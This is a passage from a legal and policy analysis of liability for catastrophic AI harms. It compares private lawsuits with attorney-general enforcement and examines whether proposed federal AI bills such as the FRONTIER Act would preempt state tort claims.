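Most of the growth in Illinois filings followed a 2019 ruling by the state's supreme court that plaintiffs didn't have to show any harm beyond the violation. Harger counts 9 cases in 2018 and 134 in 2019. The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, counts nearly 300 in 2019, almost four times the year before. The counts may differ because the two searched different court records. About 88 percent of Harger's cases involved employers that used biometric scans to record working hours. Edgeworth Economics' *Analyzing Biometric Data Privacy Class Action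 Settlements* found a similar share, 78 percent, among more than 100 settlements.

Meta also faced suits under both states' laws over the same feature, which suggested names for faces in users' photos. Private lawyers sued in 2015, and the company agreed to pay $650 million in 2020. Texas sued in 2022, shortly after that settlement and after Meta had dropped the feature, as The Texas Lawbook recounts. The Texas Attorney General then secured $1.4 billion, more than twice as much, but started seven years later and may have benefited from the private lawyers' work. Hunton dates the Texas law to 2009, while Perkins Coie's *Rip Van Wrinkle* puts it seven years before the Illinois act, or about 2001, so Texas waited either 13 or about 21 years to bring its first case.

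This comparison covers two states, and many of the figures come from business groups that dislike private suits. Harger's employer, the Chamber of Progress, represents technology companies. The studies count lawsuits and payments but don't measure whether companies in Illinois handled people's data more safely. There is some sign that the suits changed behaviour. In May 2020 Clearview AI, a facial recognition company facing claims under the Illinois act, ended its contracts with every customer based there except law enforcement.

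The Illinois experience is most relevant to disclosure duties. If any resident could claim $1,000 whenever a developer published its safety framework late, lawyers would probably file many cases. It is much less relevant to a bill like the ARCH Act, which requires actual harm above a high threshold, because disasters are far rarer than fingerprint scans. The long delay in Texas is a better guide to how AI laws might be enforced, since an attorney general with a new power and few technical staff might wait for someone else to find the first violation.

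### Studies of malpractice and product safety

Medical malpractice provides better evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit prevents injuries, because researchers can compare similar patients under different rules. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019) and found that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to their health. In this setting, liability seems to have led doctors to provide more care without making patients safer.

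Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reached a different result in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022). They studied five states that capped damages for pain and suffering and similar losses between 2003 and 2005. Hospital safety gradually worsened in those states compared with states that made no such change.

For accidents more generally, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared state death rates from 1981 to 2000 in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007). They found that several limits on liability, including product liability reforms, were associated with fewer deaths, and estimated that the reforms as a whole were associated with about 24,000 fewer. One possible reason is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But states that limited liability may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the military study.

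None of these findings applies easily to frontier AI. Hospitals treat so many patients that researchers can detect a small change in the injury rate, while critical harm is so rare that nobody could tell whether a new law had cut the risk by a fifth. Doctors also have insurance that pays most awards and a long-established profession that defines good care. Cheaper products don't help a bystander injured by an AI agent. The studies mainly show that larger damages don't automatically improve safety.

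### Who should be trusted to sue

Opponents of private suits argue that lawyers bring them for the fees. In the eight Illinois consumer settlements that Harger examined, people received $506 on average and each law firm received $11.5 million. But a firm's fee pays for work on behalf of everyone in the class, and if 100,000 people receive $506 each, they get $50.6 million in total. Legislators can also correct a badly drafted right to sue, as they did in Illinois. After the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The legislature limited each person to a single recovery in 2024, and new class actions in 2025 fell to their lowest level in at least eight years, according to a law firm's count in Legal Newsline (2026).

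Victims can also sue too rarely. In Shavell's example, a company could prevent a harm with certainty by spending a hundredth of the victim's loss, but a lawsuit would cost more than that loss. No victim sues, so the company does nothing. Class actions help, and so do attorneys general, who don't need to make a profit on each case.

In another paper, the Institute for Legal Reform argues that agencies balance penalties, deterrence, innovation and consumer protection better than private lawyers do. An official can decline a case that would do more harm than good, but the same discretion lets the official spare a company that employs many voters or might later hire the official's staff. Private suits check that discretion, because a developer would have to win over every potential plaintiff and not just one office.

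Another common worry is that two juries could hear the same evidence about a model's safeguards and disagree about whether the developer was careless. Shavell notes that such errors can push companies into taking too much care, which for a developer might mean withholding a useful model. Judges can limit the inconsistency by trying a few representative cases first, and appeals courts can reduce extreme awards. Public enforcement isn't uniform either, since 50 state attorneys general can interpret the same conduct differently.

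Compensation seems to be the clearest advantage of private suits. After the Meta settlement, Texas didn't say whether the money would go into the state's general fund, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Shavell, however, argues that ordinary insurance compensates people much more cheaply than lawsuits do, so the main justification for liability has to be that it prevents harm. That argument is convincing for a car crash, where the victim probably has health insurance, but less so for an AI disaster, because Trout finds the economy "largely uninsured" against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A public fund could compensate victims, but taxpayers would bear the cost unless developers paid into it.

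Private lawsuits can reveal facts that a company would rather hide, but companies often settle before trial and may insist on confidentiality. An attorney general has less reason to accept a secret settlement. Regulators can also compare incidents at several companies, while a family's lawyer usually sees the records of only one.

### Mixed designs

The simplest combination makes officials responsible for preventing harm and lets private plaintiffs sue only after a violation has injured someone. An attorney general could, for example, penalise a developer for skipping a promised test even if nobody had been hurt. This would avoid suits like those in Illinois over violations that hurt nobody. But if the attorney general ignored a dangerous violation, nobody else could act until it caused harm.

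The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters when the government doesn't. A citizen must usually give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice, which gives the government the first chance to act, and can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing its own case in court. A similar rule for frontier AI would let a watchdog group enforce a developer's safety framework if the attorney general declined to, although in federal court the group would still need standing.

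Requiring an official's consent to private suits gives the government more control over them. The requirement would screen out trivial suits, but an official too close to a developer could block good ones. A legislature could reduce that danger by making officials explain a refusal in writing and by treating silence after 60 days as consent.

The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, lets a person who knows of a fraud sue on the government's behalf. The case stays secret at first while officials decide whether to take it over. If it succeeds, the person usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. A similar rule would suit frontier AI, where an engineer may be the only source outsiders have for what happened in a lab. But 30 percent of California's $1 million maximum penalty is $300,000, which is little compensation for ending a career at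 an AI company, so the penalties would have to be larger.

States can also hire private lawyers for public cases. Claims Journal reported that Texas's team in the Meta case included the plaintiffs' firm Keller Postman. This could give a small attorney general's office the staff and technical experts it needs without giving up control of the case. But a firm whose fee depends on the amount recovered may prefer a large payment to an order that makes the developer's models safer.

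In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that developers who opt into private oversight receive protection from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. The protection would be either complete or a presumption in the developer's favour that victims could rebut. Developers would still be liable under statutes such as consumer protection laws, and in tort for harm that didn't arise from a user's misuse.

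Complete protection from liability would weaken developers' incentives most for disasters they can afford to pay for. If a user's attack would cause $5 billion of harm, the threat of damages gives a developer with $20 billion a full incentive to prevent it, and protection would remove that incentive. For a $200 billion attack, the same developer could pay only a tenth of the damages, so protection would remove a weaker incentive. A legislature that wanted to offer developers something in exchange for oversight could instead cap their liability at what they and their insurers can pay. Victims would lose little of what they could have collected, and developers would still have a reason to prevent the disasters that damages can deter.

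## Federal law and the survival of state claims

Most of the claims victims could bring after an AI disaster come from state law, and Congress can take them away. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so state law gives way where the two conflict, a doctrine called preemption. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute displacing state AI laws, but several proposals would, and a word or two in each could decide whether victims can still sue.

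### Express and implied preemption

Preemption is express when a federal statute says which state laws it displaces. It is implied when the statute doesn't say so but the state law can't operate alongside it, perhaps because nobody could obey both or because the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose. If federal regulators ordered developers to keep a weapons test secret and a state ordered them to publish it, the state rule would be preempted even if Congress had never mentioned it.

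Many statutes also contain a savings clause, which lists the laws or claims they do not override. Such a clause doesn't always preserve a claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Under the federal statute, meeting a federal standard did not excuse a company from common-law liability. The US Supreme Court still rejected her claim, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices and a verdict for her would have removed that choice.

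### When a jury's verdict is a "requirement"

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter, and federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement" on such a device that differed from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that "requirement" normally includes duties under judge-made law, because liability for a design pressures the manufacturer to change it. Riegel's negligence and strict liability claims failed, even though negligence law applies to every product, and federal law gave him no other way to get compensation. Only state claims that matched the federal requirements could survive.

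*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) reached the opposite result. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a different boat safety standard, but a savings clause provided that compliance with federal rules did not relieve anyone of "liability at common law". The Court unanimously let the suit proceed. It read "a law or regulation" to mean statutes and regulations, not jury verdicts, and reasoned that a savings clause for common-law liability implies that some common-law suits survive.

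The engine maker also pointed out that the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it. The Court replied that a decision not to regulate doesn't stop a state from holding a company liable. AI developers would face the same reply if they argued that federal officials had looked at a model and done nothing.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

In the text that Representative Lori Trahan's office published, section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

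1. disclosing information about catastrophic risk;
2. outside audits and verification concerning that risk;
3. reporting safety incidents to government.

The list begins with wording like the boat statute's and ends with wording like the medical device statute's, so developers could cite *Riegel* to argue that "other requirement" includes jury verdicts. But the section preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers, as well as rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' rules on their own use of AI. The section has no expiry date.

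Section 9's bar on state law covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. Those duties apply to developers of frontier models, while section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size. A company with a small, specialised biology model might not have to disclose anything under federal law, and no state could require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks.

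Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital network, 60 patients die, and their families sue the developer for negligence because it released the agent without basic safeguards. The suit should survive, because careless design and release are not among the three areas and negligence law applies to everyone. A claim that the developer should have warned the hospital about bad test results is less certain to survive, because it concerns disclosure. The savings clause should still protect it, because other manufacturers also have a duty to warn.

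Implied preemption would be a greater threat to the families' claims. The savings clause begins "Nothing in this section", so those claims could still conflict with the rest of the bill. If a licensed assessor had found the agent's precautions acceptable, the developer would cite *Geier* and argue that a jury can't punish a release that the federal system had accepted. The families could cite *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court let a patient who had lost part of her arm sue a drug company even though federal regulators had approved the drug's label. They would probably win, because no provision of the bill says that a good assessment protects developers from liability. Congress could remove the doubt by copying the boat statute's sentence about liability at common law.

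The families might instead ask a California court to presume negligence because the developer breached SB 53 by skipping a test promised in its safety framework. The Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws section 9 is aimed at. If section 9 displaces SB 53, the families can no longer rely on that breach, but they keep their ordinary negligence claim.

The text may not achieve what its sponsors intended. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it, and running a promised test is not disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. The word "new" is a bigger problem because the bill doesn't say what an obligation must be newer than. If it means obligations created after the federal act, SB 53 isn't new and survives in full. If it means obligations the federal act doesn't already impose, states could keep rules that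 match the federal ones. The sponsors' summary supports a third reading, in which the existing state laws fall, but judges give such summaries much less weight than the text.

The families could try to base the presumption on the federal act, which would also require large developers to follow their frameworks. But those developers would have up to a year after enactment to write one, while section 9 contains no delay. A disaster during that year could happen after SB 53 is displaced but before a federal framework is in place. Postponing section 9 until the federal duties begin would prevent this.

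SB 53's protection for employees should survive, because a worker's report to the attorney general is not a report by the developer. Its survival matters because the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent protection, an omission the advocacy group ARI has criticised.

The ARCH Act would impose strict liability only on AI developers, so the savings clause for general laws would not protect it. It probably doesn't need that protection, because a duty to compensate the dead and injured is not a duty to disclose, hire an auditor or report. Developers could argue that Congress meant to keep states out of AI development altogether, because another part of the savings clause lets states regulate deployers only if they impose no obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". However, that condition applies to one exception and doesn't widen the bar itself.

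Special rules of evidence are more vulnerable to preemption. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep test results for victims' lawsuits. Giving those results to a victim is disclosure to an "other person", which section 9 covers. Ordinary court orders to produce documents should survive because any defendant can receive one.

Section 9 would stop Illinois from demanding a stricter audit, but not from abolishing the families' negligence claim through a shield like SB 3444. The section stops states from imposing obligations, and a shield imposes none, because a developer that doesn't want the protection can ignore its conditions. SB 3444 itself would lapse once overlapping federal requirements existed, but another state could pass a shield without that provision and accept the federal documents as proof of compliance. A careless developer could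 then satisfy both governments by publishing one set of documents.

That could change if the bill returns in a different form. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trahan published a section-by-section summary on November 19 calling for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal bill. A floor would preserve most of SB 53's successors, but it would be hard to apply to laws that differ in kind. For example, someone would have to decide whether a state with strict incident reports and no audits is more protective than the federal rule. A liability shield is clearly less protective in the ordinary sense, but the FRONTIER Act has no compensation rule to compare it with, so Congress would need to mention shields expressly.

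The July text was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor either. Democrats will control the House from January, when the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is already being rewritten to protect stronger state rules.

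### The Great American AI Act's broader bar

The discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released on June 4, 2026 would have displaced much more state law. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" covered what a developer does before deployment, and that the draft's federal disclosure and audit duties would also have expired after three years.

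Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent. He expects them to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs and other animals that could not stand and walk without help, although federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it in effect regulated how they operated. By the same reasoning, a state rule on selling chatbots might be preempted if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

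Ordinary tort claims were more likely to survive the draft than claims under a strict liability statute. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said the draft would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims", but a strict liability statute is neither common law nor generally applicable. The ARCH Act is especially vulnerable to preemption because it declares development and training themselves abnormally dangerous. A developer would argue that the act pressures it to train models differently, and the state would reply that the developer can train however it likes as long as it pays for the harm.

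If a state's judges had decided that frontier development was abnormally dangerous, their rule would have counted as common law and survived, but a court might have suspended the same rule for three years if the legislature had enacted it.

| State law or claim | FRONTIER Act, July text | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence suit | Survives, unless a court finds an implied conflict | Survives, with the same risk |
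| Negligence suit that relies on a breach of SB 53 | Uncertain, because "new" is ambiguous | Loses the help of SB 53 for three years |
| Strict liability act for AI developers only | Probably survives | Doubtful for three years |
| Shield like SB 3444 | Survives | Probably survives |

More than 200 lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose the draft's preemption, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They objected that it would override state laws on developing any AI model without a federal framework to replace those protections. The objection is fair for subjects such as training on child abuse material, but not for catastrophic risk, which the draft's framework did cover. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with the narrower bar. Bullock had argued for this approach, in which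 Congress displaces only the state rules it replaces.

### Drafts in the Senate and from Anthropic

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would combine a federal duty of care with a provision overriding state AI laws, Stan reports. They had published no text by mid-September. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that month that the committee might hold a session to amend and vote on a bill. It had cancelled an earlier session before the August recess.

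Whether state claims survive depends largely on what the senators mean by overriding AI laws. If the override covers only statutes written for AI, negligence claims survive. If it covers every state "requirement" concerning catastrophic risk and has no savings clause, *Riegel* would support a developer's argument that those claims are preempted. The federal duty might not replace them, because developers would owe it to officials. A law requiring developers to be careful could then leave the families of 200 people killed in a nerve agent attack worse off than they would be today.

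In October, Anthropic was lobbying for its own bill. According to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware, which relays a Politico report, the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence.

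A power to block releases doesn't by itself cancel negligence claims. After a disaster, though, a developer would argue that officials could have stopped the model and chose not to. *Sprietsma* is a good answer if officials merely failed to act, but a weaker one if they examined the model and formally decided that the public should have it, because that looks more like the deliberate choice in *Geier*. A provision expressly preserving common-law claims would protect victims in both cases. Supporting such a provision would be consistent with Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield in Illinois.

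Neither these drafts nor Senator Maria Cantwell's framework has become law, so for now they do not affect state tort claims.

### What executive orders can do

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast.

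An order like this can direct federal lawyers, but it can't repeal a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas courts set aside a state rule limiting repeat appeals, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power. The task force must therefore persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, for example by burdening interstate commerce too heavily. The same limits apply to the executive order of September 2026.

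An order would be even harder to use against a private lawsuit. When a family sues a developer for negligence, the state isn't the defendant and there may be no AI law to challenge. The Justice Department could file a brief supporting the developer, but the judge would be free to disagree.

Federal pressure can still influence state law without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court decided the cases. Colorado had other reasons to revise an unpopular statute, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

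In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, and in *Wyeth* the Supreme Court refused to defer to a similar declaration by drug regulators. The commission's view could still encourage developers to argue preemption, which would delay victims' cases and add to their legal costs even if the argument failed.

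### One national rule or state authority

Obernolte and Trahan argued for national rules on the grounds that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote, in a passage DLA Piper quotes. Uniformity also saves developers from preparing several versions of the same report. The argument for uniformity is more serious for liability, because a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. A jury in one state could effectively set the design for the whole country, including for people who would have accepted more risk for a more useful model.

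Carmakers and drug companies already sell nationally under 50 sets of state tort law. Verdicts differ between states, and companies respond by designing for the stricter states or paying damages when they lose. The cost of duplicate paperwork is a good reason for a single disclosure rule, but it hardly justifies leaving an injured person without a claim. If Congress also wanted uniform liability, it could create a federal claim for victims, as the AI LEAD Act would.

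Bullock makes a better case for federal action, which is that the Commerce Department has the expertise to write detailed rules and license auditors in a way no state agency can match. He describes xAI's framework as a bare outline that still complies with SB 53, because the law sets no minimum quality. Federal regulators could demand more, but unlike a victim's right to sue, their willingness to do so depends on who runs the department. Bullock himself notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

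The first argument for state authority is that states passed three frontier AI laws while Congress passed none. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Bullock worried most that the June draft would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the need for stronger rules may be clearer. A permanent bar, like the one in section 9, would make that problem worse if Congress failed to update its own rules.

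Congress can create federal emergency powers without displacing state tort law. There are strong reasons for such powers, because states can't address some dangers themselves. California, for example, has no intelligence service to identify groups trying to make a pathogen, and it can't negotiate with other countries over a model that attackers might run abroad.

State authority lets a state shield developers from liability as well as regulate them, and a legislature that wants a large AI company's jobs and taxes may be tempted to do so. If the attack happened in another state, courts would have to decide which state's law applied, and a developer would argue for the one with the shield. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum for compensation too, so that states could give victims more rights against developers but not fewer.
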